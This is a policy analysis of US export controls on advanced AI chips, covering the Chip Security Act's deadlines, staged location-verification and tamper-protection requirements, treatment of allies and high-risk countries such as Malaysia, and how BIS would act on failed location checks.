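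Smuggling chips through shell companies would also take more work under the lower limit. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 chips would need six shell companies under the old limit and 50 under the new one. But rebuilding.tech notes that someone can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars, so the extra cost would be small compared with the profit on 10,000 chips. The paperwork and the risk of discovery would probably deter more smugglers than the cost.

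The draft rule needs a separate, later start date for its tamper-protection condition. It requires certified chips to be tamper-resistant or tamper-evident in both stages, but hardened packaging will not exist 60 days after publication. At first, BIS would have to accept whatever protection the chips' existing key storage provides.

Burga cites as a precedent a 2016 rule that lets companies send sensitive data abroad without the usual restrictions if they encrypt it to a set standard. All the large American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard. This shows that companies will build products to meet a published condition if it brings them business. But strong encryption already existed in 2016, so the precedent supports a deadline for location checks better than a deadline for hardware that nobody has tested yet.

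BIS deleted the Low Processing Performance exception in November 2026 along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The two-stage certificate could still work with a different reward, such as the softer review policy described in the previous section.

### The Chip Security Act's deadlines

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every exported advanced AI chip. The department would have had a year to assess further mechanisms, and then two more years to require any it found appropriate.

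The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a rewrite dated 15 July, extended the department's deadline from 180 days to one year. It also allowed site audits and companies' own certifications as alternatives to ping checks, and clarified that the Act did not direct the department to require kill switches.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its text of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, although Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main deadlines and compares them with those in the earlier version. The dates in the table assume that the President signs the Act on 31 December 2026.

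| Step | May 2025 text | Date | March 2026 text | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanism | Required within 180 days | End of June 2027 | Required within 1 year | End of 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | End of 2027 | Within 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms | Required within 2 years of the assessment, if appropriate | End of 2029 | Allowed within 2 years of the assessment, if appropriate | End of 2030 |

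The change from "shall" to "may" in the last row matters more than the extra year. Under the 2025 text, the department had to act by the end of 2029 if it found a suitable mechanism. The March 2026 text would let it find one and do nothing, so the end of 2030 is only the last date on which it may act. The department would repeat the assessment every year for three years, and each repeat arguably gives it another two years to decide.

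#### The June 2026 version

On 28 June 2026 Huizenga offered the Act again as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the March deadlines and added two earlier ones. Within 210 days of enactment, the department would report to Congress on the mechanisms it had chosen, and within 270 days it would propose detailed regulations. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the report would be due on 29 July 2027 and the proposed regulations on 27 September.

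That would leave 95 days before the final rule and the requirement itself were due. If the public had 60 days to comment, officials would have 35 to read the comments and revise the rule. Companies might learn the final details on the day they had to comply. A chip designer would therefore have to start work from the July report, or earlier, and risk building the wrong thing.

The June version also weakened the first requirement. The March version required the rule to make companies report chips that failed verification, but the June version let the department choose whether to include that duty. The requirement would also apply only as far as it was consistent with the department's own recommendations in the July report. If officials recommended nothing stronger than audits, companies would not have to do more.

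The June version also drops some of the more ambitious features of the 2025 text, which directed the department to study ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how illegally acquired chips function. It does not direct the department to require anything that hinders a chip's performance, or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. BIS would keep its other powers under the Export Control Reform Act, so it could still ask for such features in a licence.

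The Act promises exporters little in return. The department would have to develop incentives and recommend whether to relax controls on chips with approved mechanisms, but nobody would have to adopt its recommendations. The July 2025 rewrite suggested faster licence processing as a reward. BIS should guarantee a reward in its own rules, because the companies that have to build the features are best placed to delay them.

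### The December 2026 defence bill

Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, released the text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 8 December 2026. The bill includes new duties for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). These duties come from the Chip Security Act, according to a South Korean report, *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (Busan Ilbo, 2026). Companies would have to equip AI chips exported for data centres with a security mechanism that can verify whether someone has diverted them.

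The bill had not passed by 9 December. The House could vote on it that week, but it still needed the Senate's approval and the President's signature. News that the House has already passed the defence bill refers to an earlier version, which it approved on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats opposed that version because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked their own chamber's bill a week earlier for the same reason. The chip measures have support in both parties, but a dispute unrelated to chips could still delay them.

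Busan Ilbo gives no deadline for the tracking duty, although it reports that the Commerce Department would have 150 days to issue the separate rules on chipmaking equipment. The dates here are calculated from the March and June versions, so companies should check them against the final law before planning around them. If the President signs in January or February, every date moves back by the same amount.

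### How quickly older chips lose importance

The first requirement would apply to chips exported after it takes effect, so a scheme's designers need to know how much chips exported earlier will matter. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year.

With steady growth, the total ever sold grows at the same rate as yearly sales. If nobody retires any chips, the total n years after the end of 2026 is 2.5ⁿ times as large as it was then. The share that companies had sold before 2027 is therefore

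1 ÷ 2.5ⁿ.

| End of year | Total computing power (end of 2026 = 100) | Share sold before 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 100% |
| 2027 | 250 | 40% |
| 2028 | 625 | 16% |
| 2029 | 1,563 | 6.4% |
| 2030 | 3,906 | 2.6% |

If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, the older chips would still make up 67% of the total at the end of 2027 and 20% at the end of 2030. Retirements would lower their share, because owners usually retire the oldest chips first. Epoch's figure also covers sales inside the United States, which the Act would not affect, so the table applies to exported chips only if exports grow at the same rate.

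The same growth makes delay more harmful. By the middle of 2027 the total would be about 158, so companies would sell 92 units of computing power in the second half of the year, nearly as much as in all the years before 2027. Because drafters changed the first deadline from 180 days to one year, those 92 units could be sold without a required mechanism.

The delay to stronger mechanisms has a much larger effect. Chips sold from 2027 to 2030 would provide more than 97% of all computing power at the end of 2030, and under the March 2026 timetable they might all have nothing better than the first mechanism. Even if BIS then required stronger mechanisms on every new chip, chips sold before 2031 would still provide 16% of the total at the end of 2032.

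Whether BIS can ignore older chips once they provide only a small share of the world's computing power depends on the purpose of the controls. A stock below 3% of the total hardly matters if the aim is to preserve an American lead, but it could still be enough for a military laboratory. The share also understates the administrative work, because older chips are less powerful and will therefore make up a larger share of the chips in a location register than of the world's computing power.

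### Chips already abroad

The June version of the Act would apply when someone exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would need a mechanism if its owner sold it to another Malaysian company in 2028, but not if it stayed there with the same owner. The rule would cover resale, when diversion often happens, but it would affect only owners who report their sales, because smugglers who secretly sell old chips are already breaking the law and would ignore the new duty too.

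BIS has more influence over owners who want to buy again. Suppose a cloud company has 5,000 older H100s and applies for a licence to buy 10,000 newer chips. BIS could require location checks on all 15,000 as a condition of the new licence, since the older chips need only a firmware update. For chip models that cannot take the update, it could accept an inspection instead. The company would have good reason to agree, and BIS would not have to reopen old licences one by one.

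BIS could also set a date by which existing installations must comply. It did this in its November 2026 rule on remote access, but that rule restricted a continuing service. Ordering every foreign owner to install new firmware on chips they bought lawfully would cause much more resentment, and BIS could not easily detect those who refused. It should start with repeat buyers and issue a general order only if it finds widespread diversion of older chips.

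BIS can prevent most stockpiling before a firmware deadline by requiring, in the licences it grants now, that buyers install an approved location check within 60 days of its release. A buyer who ordered in spring 2027 would then have the same duty as one who ordered the following year. This does not work for hardware, because adding tamper-proof enclosures to thousands of installed chips would cost too much. BIS may have to limit the size of orders in the last months before a hardware deadline.

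### The dispute over the pace

Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that the Act's deadlines are far too long given how fast AI is improving, and wants the public to press the Commerce Department to finish well before them. The department could do so, because the Act sets only the latest dates. CNAS warned in January 2024 that the need for highly effective controls could become acute within several years if AI kept improving at its recent pace. Nearly three years later, companies have not built the hardened hardware that CNAS recommended.

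Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, led to the longer deadlines in the July 2025 draft. That is plausible, since the association and other trade groups asked Congress for a full technical review that same month. But the draft gives no reasons for the longer deadlines, and officials may also have doubted that BIS could write such a rule in 180 days.

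The association's objection that the tracking requirements may be infeasible had some merit against the original bill, which required location verification on the chip itself. It is much weaker against the 2026 versions, because a company could comply through site audits, which auditors already know how to do. Newsroom America describes ping checks as the toughest option. A company that may choose an easier one should be able to meet the deadline, provided the department allows that option for its chips.

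The same flexibility weakens the case for hurrying. A requirement that took effect in June 2027 and accepted announced audits would probably miss replica servers like those in the Supermicro case. Rehman points out that the Act calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so a dishonest owner could prepare for each visit. BIS could fix this in its regulations by requiring inspections at short notice. BIS would gain more from a ping check at the end of 2027 than from a predictable audit six months earlier.

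A year still looks too long for ping checks on recent Nvidia chips, because engineers have already made a basic version work on H100s. Other chip designers have shown much less and may need the full year. The June version would let the department vary the mechanism by company and region, so the department could begin with Nvidia. But setting an earlier deadline for the company with the best technology would give the others a reason to hide their progress. BIS should therefore offer faster licence review to companies that comply early.

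The end of 2030 may be too early a deadline for stronger hardware. Under the Act, the department does not have to identify the mechanisms it wants until the end of 2028, and companies have little reason to invest before then. If they started in January 2029, they would finish between July 2030 and January 2033 by CNAS's estimate. BIS should publish draft hardware requirements in 2027 so that companies can start two years earlier, because moving the deadline forward would not solve this problem.

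### Fixed dates and readiness tests

BIS can start a new stage on a fixed date or when a feature has passed a test. A fixed date lets designers, buyers and inspectors plan, and a company cannot postpone the stage by working slowly. But officials have to choose the date before they know how the engineering will go. If they set it too early, BIS must either accept a feature that does not work or announce a delay, and after one delay companies will expect others.

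A readiness test avoids relying on an unproven feature, but it can reward a company for failing. If a duty begins only when a chip designer has a working enclosure, a designer that dislikes the duty can avoid it by never finishing the enclosure. Unwelcome duties therefore need a fixed start date. Readiness tests work best for rewards such as faster licences, because a company that wants the reward will try to pass and has a reason to tell BIS when it succeeds.

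The Act uses both methods but combines them poorly. It sets a date for the first mechanism but limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. If engineers develop a better location check in May 2027, the department may not be able to require it at the end of that year. For stronger mechanisms, the department must assess feasibility, reliability, costs and resistance to tampering, but the Act sets no threshold for any of these, so two administrations could reach opposite conclusions from the same assessment.

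The June version also has a waiver, but it would not help if the engineering ran late. The department could use it only if the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other export control powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days in advance. If a ping check were not ready on time, the department would more likely accept audits instead and keep the deadline.

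#### What a test could measure

A test needs a number that officials can't easily reinterpret. For tamper protection, a suitable measure is the cost per chip of attacking thousands of chips, which the Act already tells the department to estimate. BIS could require that this cost exceed a smuggler's margin of up to $25,000 per chip. Independent testers would need physical access to real chips, and the chip's designer should not choose them.

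Testing reliability takes a larger trial. If BIS wants to know, for example, that an enclosure raises a false alarm in fewer than one chip in 1,000 a year, it could test 3,000 chips for a year. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the trial would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms, so a trial with none would let BIS be about 95% confident that the rate is lower. Testing 6,000 chips for six months would work equally well, unless the enclosures fail more often as they age.

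Rebuilding.tech prefers to have officials judge each application against general security goals rather than precise specifications, because BIS may be unable to write such specifications for technology that does not yet exist. Companies would have to prove that their features work, which suits an agency with too few staff. Case-by-case judgement is sensible for new hardware, but it makes investment riskier for companies, since officials could reject a finished product for reasons they had not announced. The proposal accepts that a precise formula could work for better-understood features such as location checks. BIS could now publish firm numerical requirements for those features and draft ones for new hardware, with a promise not to tighten the drafts for designs already under way.

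#### An illustrative timetable

The following timetable sets dates for duties and makes rewards depend on passing tests. It assumes that BIS publishes the whole plan in early 2027 and applies it to countries where BIS's main concern is diversion.

| Start | Duty for licensed exports | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | None yet | Faster review for chips whose location check has passed an independent test |
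| January 2028 | Location check on all new chips, and on repeat buyers' older chips where firmware allows | Presumption of approval for buyers with a clean record |
| From July 2028, as each design passes | None beyond the location check | Larger orders and fewer inspections for chips with tested tamper protection |
| January 2031 | Tested tamper protection on all new chip designs | Licence exception for established buyers |

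July 2028 and January 2031 are the earliest and latest dates in CNAS's range for companies that start work in January 2027. A company that finished early could have better access than its competitors for up to two and a half years. If no company had passed by January 2031, BIS could publish a single one-year extension, during which unprotected new designs would go back to case-by-case review. Late companies would then lose sales, and BIS would not have to approve protection that had failed its test.

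## Applying the scheme to allies and other buyers

The timetable above covers only countries where BIS's main concern is diversion. BIS also has to decide which countries those are, whether close allies should take part in the scheme, and what to ask of foreign governments, which police re-exports and control inspectors' access. It tried to grade every country in January 2025 and abandoned the attempt four months later, before companies had to comply.

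### The three groups of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for the most powerful AI chips whatever their destination. It then eased that requirement to a different degree for each of three groups:

- Companies from 18 allies (Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan) could buy without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model.
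- Buyers in Country Group D:5 and Macau still faced a presumption of denial.
- Buyers everywhere else faced limits on quantity. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts this group at about 120 countries.

BIS used two tests to choose the 18 allies. Their governments had to have measures against diversion, and their companies had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A country could pass the first test by improving its customs service, but it had no clear way to pass the second. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list, so the rule split a single market in which goods move freely.

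The limits for the middle group were in TPP. The last column converts them into H200s, at 15,832 TPP each.

| Route for a buyer in the middle group | Limit in TPP | In H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
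| National validated end user, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

BIS would presume approval of ordinary licences until a country reached its cap, and refuse them after that. Chips held by validated end users did not count towards the cap, so by 2027 one validated Malaysian company could have held more than six times as many chips as all of Malaysia's ordinary licence holders. Every large operator in the middle group therefore had a strong reason to seek validated status. BIS set validated companies' allowances about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

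American and allied companies could instead become universal validated end users, which let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries under a single approval. They could place at most 25% of their computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H200s could therefore have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

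This rule was the closest BIS has come to staged licensing, because the allowances rose on published dates and a government could double its country's cap by giving assurances. But the rule mostly rewarded a company's nationality and the security of its data centres, so a chip designer gained little from building a better chip.

### Security duties that came after the chips

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* lists the many duties that both kinds of validated end user had to meet. They had to prove that nobody in an embargoed country owned or controlled them, and to report the chips at each site every February and August. A universal validated end user had to tell BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data centre, and 60 days before moving chips between countries. The cybersecurity duties followed FedRAMP High, the American government's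 strictest standard for unclassified cloud services. Other duties covered staff vetting and the transport and disposal of chips.

The rule required companies to comply with most of its provisions from 15 May 2025, but gave them until 15 January 2026 to meet the baseline security standards. Between those dates, a national validated end user's allowance would have doubled from about 60,000 H200s to 120,000. BIS would have examined each applicant first, which would have reduced the risk, but the increase should still have come after the security deadline. If a company is late in meeting the standards, BIS can hold back a larger allowance much more easily than it can recover chips already delivered. A staged scheme should raise a buyer's allowance only after the buyer has passed the relevant test.

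### The objections and the withdrawal

Nvidia called the rule misguided and warned that it would push buyers towards other suppliers. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It also promised to repeal the rule formally, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

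The complaint about paperwork was strongest where the risk of diversion was lowest, and the complaint about status was about the ranking itself. Neither was evidence that diversion was a small problem, and in November 2026 BIS imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia and four other countries because of diversion. A new scheme can avoid much of the resentment by covering fewer countries and specifying how each can leave the list.

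### Agreements with the Gulf states

After dropping the rule, the administration negotiated with some large buyers one at a time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 Blackwell chips to one company in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The Emirates accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade.

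Negotiation suits very large projects, because a government that badly wants a data centre will accept strict terms. But an investment pledge does not show where a chip is, and removing Huawei equipment protects data without stopping anyone from reselling chips. Because these deals are confidential, other buyers also learn little from them. A cloud company in Kenya, for example, could not read the Emirati terms and build a data centre that meets them.

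### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program to promote American technology abroad. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export promotion agency, opened a new phase in March 2026, inviting groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, storage, models, cybersecurity and applications during the 90 days from 1 April. According to Fudan University, a "pre-set" consortium must offer every part of the package continuously, while an "on-demand" consortium forms for one deal and supplies only what that deal needs.

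The programme could help a staged scheme because the government chooses the consortia and could require a tested location check in every package. The buyer would then get chips, firmware and access to trusted servers from the same supplier. But the programme cannot replace licensing, because its purpose is to increase sales. Officials who have just chosen a consortium to promote American exports may be reluctant to accept that its location check has failed a test.

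### The global rule that BIS withdrew

In early March 2026 Bloomberg reported that BIS was drafting another worldwide licensing rule, this time based on the size of the purchase. Fudan University's account, drawn from press reports, describes three levels:

- Purchases of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have had an exemption with conditions.
- Larger purchases would probably have needed the American government's approval before the seller could apply for a licence.
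- For more than 200,000 chips for one company, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the President's policy, and by 13 March the government had withdrawn it. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a former Biden administration official, thought such a rule could help prevent diversion. But he criticised its worldwide scope, which he took as a sign that the administration wanted a bargaining tool to use on allies.

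Grading by order size avoids ranking countries, but it would have burdened a German research institute that wanted 1,200 chips. Smugglers could also have split their orders among shell companies, unless the conditions on small purchases had exposed them. The researchers at Fudan suggest that BIS might have required location checks even for small purchases. They infer this from the Chip Security Act and cite no report that the draft included such checks.

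### What allies can do in law

BIS can regulate most AI chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule, but it can't make foreign customs officers enforce American law. Allies would have to act under their own laws, which are narrower. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* compares the powers of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with those of the United States.

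| Kind of control | American example | What the allies can do |
|---|---|---|
| On listed goods | Entry 3A090 for AI chips | Add goods to their own lists, as the Netherlands and Japan did for chipmaking equipment in 2023 |
| On named buyers | The Entity List | Use narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; the EU has to use sanctions |
| On the use of a product | Making advanced chips in China | Restrict mainly military uses and weapons of mass destruction, with possibly wider powers in the EU |
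| On services by citizens | Americans' help for advanced Chinese chip factories | Restrict help with weapons of mass destruction |

An ally could require location checks using only its power to control exports of listed goods. It could add advanced AI chips to its list and grant export licences only for chips with an approved check. The headquarters rule would be harder to copy because it depends on who owns the buyer, and the allies have much weaker powers over particular buyers.

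Most allies base their export control lists on international agreements, which change too slowly for this scheme. The main agreement for such goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, adds items by consensus, usually once a year, and adding one can take up to three years. Russia is a member and can block additions, and the arrangement forbids controls aimed at a particular country. The allies would therefore have to pass separate national rules and agree on a common starting date.

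In March 2023 the Netherlands and Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment to match the American ones, but Japan did not enforce its controls until July and the Netherlands waited until September. Chinese buyers used the delay to stock up. China imported $5 billion of this equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from those two countries.

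CSIS stresses that legal powers explain only part of the allies' delay, since the Netherlands and Japan acted under existing laws. They also needed the political will to act and enough staff to enforce the rules. Washington can affect their willingness. Its December 2024 controls covered South Korean memory and chipmaking equipment but offered a possible exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent rules. BIS could offer allied chip designers a similar exchange by accepting their own government's certificate for a location check instead of requiring a second American test.

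### What the scheme needs from other governments

Trusted servers have to be near the chips, within about 14 km for a data centre in Hanoi. A company could rent space for a server without involving the government, but the results would be more credible if a local regulator ran one server and an independent company ran another. Neighbours such as Singapore and Malaysia could also share servers.

BIS officials need the host government's consent to inspect a site. Local inspectors can arrive at short notice, speak the language and compare a company's claims with its tax and electricity records. But they may be reluctant to embarrass a large investor, so joint inspections would be safer for the biggest sites.

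Re-export enforcement depends almost entirely on the host country. In November 2026 Malaysia announced that it would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" and asked Washington for a list of importers (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

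Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects. The government has told their operators not to host, supply or trade with Megaspeed and six related companies, which the United States blacklisted in November. But customs officers can't stop similar companies if they don't know which companies own chips. The register used for location checks would give them that information. BIS should offer partner governments access to the records for their own territory, which would take little effort and give those governments a practical reason to take part.

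### Which countries should come first

BIS could begin with its closest allies, with the countries where diversion is most likely, or with everyone at once.

| Order | Risk reduced | Burden | Diplomatic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest allies first | Little, because the main known cases run through other countries | New duties for buyers who now need no licence | Moderate: allies may ask why they are going first |
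| High diversion risk first | A lot, until smugglers change their routes | Mostly on buyers who already need a licence | High in a few countries |
| All at once | Most, if BIS can manage it | Every exporter and foreign buyer, and BIS itself | Widespread, though no country is singled out |

Many buyers in allied countries need no licence, so BIS could not set licence conditions for them. Starting with allies still has some appeal, because Japanese or Dutch data centres would probably cooperate and engineers could fix mistakes before facing smugglers.

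The two largest alleged diversion cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, both involve Southeast Asia. Investigators may find more cases in the region partly because they look there more often, but these cases are still the best evidence BIS has. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has already judged that the five countries BIS added in November pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, as Johnson reported.

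Suppose, for illustration, that smugglers divert 100,000 chips to China each year, 80,000 of them through high-risk countries and 5,000 through close allies. Suppose also that location checks stop half of the smuggling wherever they apply, but smugglers reroute half of the blocked chips through countries without checks. Checks in the high-risk countries would then block 40,000 chips a year, but 20,000 of those would still reach China, for a net reduction of 20,000. Checks in the allied countries could stop at most 5,000, even if they worked perfectly. Worldwide checks would stop 50,000 but might take a year longer to prepare.

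Over three years, the order covering only high-risk countries would stop 60,000 chips, and the worldwide order, which would start a year later, would stop 100,000. Starting in high-risk countries and extending the checks worldwide after a year would stop 120,000. The ranking depends on the assumptions, especially on how easily smugglers change routes, but the example shows why BIS should start with the high-risk countries and prepare to expand. If smugglers move to only a few new places, BIS need not extend the checks to the whole world.

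Close allies should still take part in other ways from the start. Their governments could host servers, and their laboratories could examine the firmware, which would reassure buyers who distrust an American test. If the Chip Security Act requires a wider rollout, the Commerce Department could require ping checks in high-risk countries and accept lighter evidence from Germany or Japan, as the Act's June version would allow.

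BIS should also publish the conditions a country must meet to leave the high-risk group, such as keeping a register of chips, prosecuting illegal re-exports and allowing inspections at short notice. If Malaysia met those conditions, its buyers could move to a licence exception that still required the location check but not an application.

### An invented data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Johor has 1,000 H100s and wants to expand. It rents 600 of them, or about 9.5 million TPP, to two Chinese companies. This is below the 12 million TPP that it may provide to such customers without a licence. The table shows how the illustrative timetable in the previous section would apply to the company.

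| Date and order | What the company must prove | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2027: 2,000 chips | Its ownership, large customers and site security; it also agrees to install a location check within 60 days of release | An ordinary licence after case-by-case review |
| Autumn 2027: 3,000 chips | That the model it is buying has a location check that passed an independent test | Faster review |
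| Spring 2028: 4,000 chips | That its new and older chips pass regular checks, and that its chip list and customer reports are accurate | A presumption of approval |
| 2029: 10,000 chips | That the new chips have tested tamper protection | A larger order and fewer inspections |
| 2031: further orders | The same protection on any new chip design, and a clean record | A licence exception, with no application |

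Cutting the review of the company's second order from six months to two would bring in roughly $14 million of extra revenue before electricity and other costs. This assumes that it rents out 3,000 chips at $2 an hour and keeps them busy 80% of the time, which earns about $3.5 million a month. Even if it spent $1 million a year on compliance staff, it would have good reason to take part. If BIS still took six months, the company would have this expense without the benefit, so BIS should commit to a time limit for buyers who have met the conditions.

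The number of chips the company could rent to Chinese customers without a licence would not rise as the company grew. With 20,000 chips, it could still rent them only about 757 H200s, under 4% of its chips even if all were H200s. Some operators may earn more from Chinese customers than they would from new American chips, and the scheme would offer them little. According to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026), Malaysia has asked Washington to explain how the new rules treat data centre services to third parties. The company would need to know this before signing long contracts.

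A Malaysian company would need a licence to buy chips that a local competitor with an American parent could buy without one, as long as the exporter reported the sale. The Malaysian company could reasonably call this unfair. The exemption also leaves a security gap, since thieves can steal chips from an American-owned building too. BIS could narrow the gap by requiring the exporter's reports to include the results of location checks.

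BIS would face a harder problem if a Chinese investor bought the Johor company in 2029. New purchases would then fall under the headquarters rule, but thousands of chips would already be in the building. BIS should not expect the Malaysian government to block the investment, so the original licences should require the company to notify BIS before any change of control and to get permission to keep using the chips afterwards.

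### Sovereignty

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Malaysia's parliament on 1 December 2026 that the country would accept American conditions on chips that American companies make there. But he refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

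Anwar was speaking mainly about factories, but the distinction also applies to data centres. A location check on American chips does not stop a Chinese company from building a factory in Penang or filling a data centre with Huawei chips. Malaysia also has a lot of investment to protect. It has attracted nearly $100 billion for data centres since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and its government has told data centres to obey the American rules. BIS is therefore more likely to get Malaysia's help with conditions on chips than with conditions on who may invest there.

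Fudan University, in Shanghai, objects more broadly to the rule that BIS withdrew, arguing that data centres abroad become in effect an American "enclave" if American officials can enter them and read their logs. Its analysis is critical of American policy throughout, but officials in Europe or Southeast Asia could easily share this concern. Joint inspections under local law or a server run by the host country's own regulator would address part of it, but the American government would still decide who gets the next shipment.

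Buyers may also fear that Washington will use its licences to extract unrelated concessions, and the Gulf investment pledges and the draft rule's matching investment give them good reason to. BIS could state in the regulations that it will judge applications under the scheme only on diversion, end use and security, and that it will give written reasons for any refusal. A later administration could remove that promise, so cautious governments will keep looking for other suppliers even if BIS makes it.

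### Surveillance and legal risk

Fudan University says that the withdrawn rule would have required medium-sized buyers to disclose a data centre's purpose, its customers and even the design of the AI models it ran. A European cloud company might worry that this information would reach its American competitors. The model licence condition requires only a list of chips and the names of large customers. The host country's regulator could hold the customer names and release them to BIS only when there is evidence of a violation. This would slow some investigations but make the scheme much easier for allied governments to defend at home.

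A location check could also create legal trouble for honest companies. Under General Prohibition Ten of the EAR, nobody may sell, move, finance or service an item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. If 50 chips miss their checks, a repair company that sees the results may be unsure whether it can still service the servers. A cautious lawyer would tell it to stop, and an ordinary network fault could then interrupt work for hundreds of customers. BIS should state in the licence that a missed check is not by itself knowledge of a violation, and that companies may keep servicing the chips while the owner investigates, provided the owner reports the failure on time.

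## Acting on alerts and measuring results

Most missed location checks will have innocent causes, such as a dead chip or a faulty network. BIS therefore needs a routine that clears honest owners quickly but leads to an inspection, a suspended licence or a prosecution when someone has moved the chips. It already has most of the legal powers for this, but too few staff to use them on thousands of alerts. Auditors have also found that it does not always finish the checks it starts.

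### One failed check from start to finish

Suppose the cloud company in Kuala Lumpur has received its first 1,000 H200s under the model licence condition, and one chip misses its weekly check. The case could go through six steps:

1. Repeat test: The server's operator sends new challenges at different times of day and from a second server. It needs no power beyond the terms of the licence. The chip still does not answer, and neither do 39 others from the same delivery.
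2. Explanation: Once the chips have gone 30 days without passing, the buyer has five working days to report them to BIS. It says they are away for repair. BIS can subpoena the American exporter's repair records, but it has little practical power over a Malaysian company, which cooperates mainly because it wants the other 2,000 chips.
3. Inspection: The buyer has 14 days to show the chips to an inspector. BIS can send its own officer if Malaysia agrees, or the licence can name a private auditor. Avellar notes that BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors, though one would help it to cover more sites.
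4. Report to BIS: Within five days of a visit by its own officer, a BIS specialist records the result and recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A supervisor makes the final decision. After an unfavourable rating, the specialist must put the company on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead. After an unverified one, the specialist must also nominate it for the public Unverified List, whose members cannot receive goods under licence exceptions.
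5. Suspension: The exporter must hold the next lot, because 4% of the delivered chips are missing and the limit is 1%. BIS can suspend the licence without notice and detain unauthorised shipments.
6. Penalties and prosecution: BIS can fine the companies responsible and ban them from receiving American exports. The Justice Department decides whether to bring criminal charges. It must prove a wilful violation, for which the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

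Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, listed most of these powers in Senate testimony. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement of Russia* (2026) describes the ratings.

The exporter would stop the next lot about six weeks after the chips last passed a check. A prosecution would take far longer, because BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close a case. It had closed only seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases that the auditors counted. Suspension is therefore the main sanction that can work while a buyer is still ordering chips.

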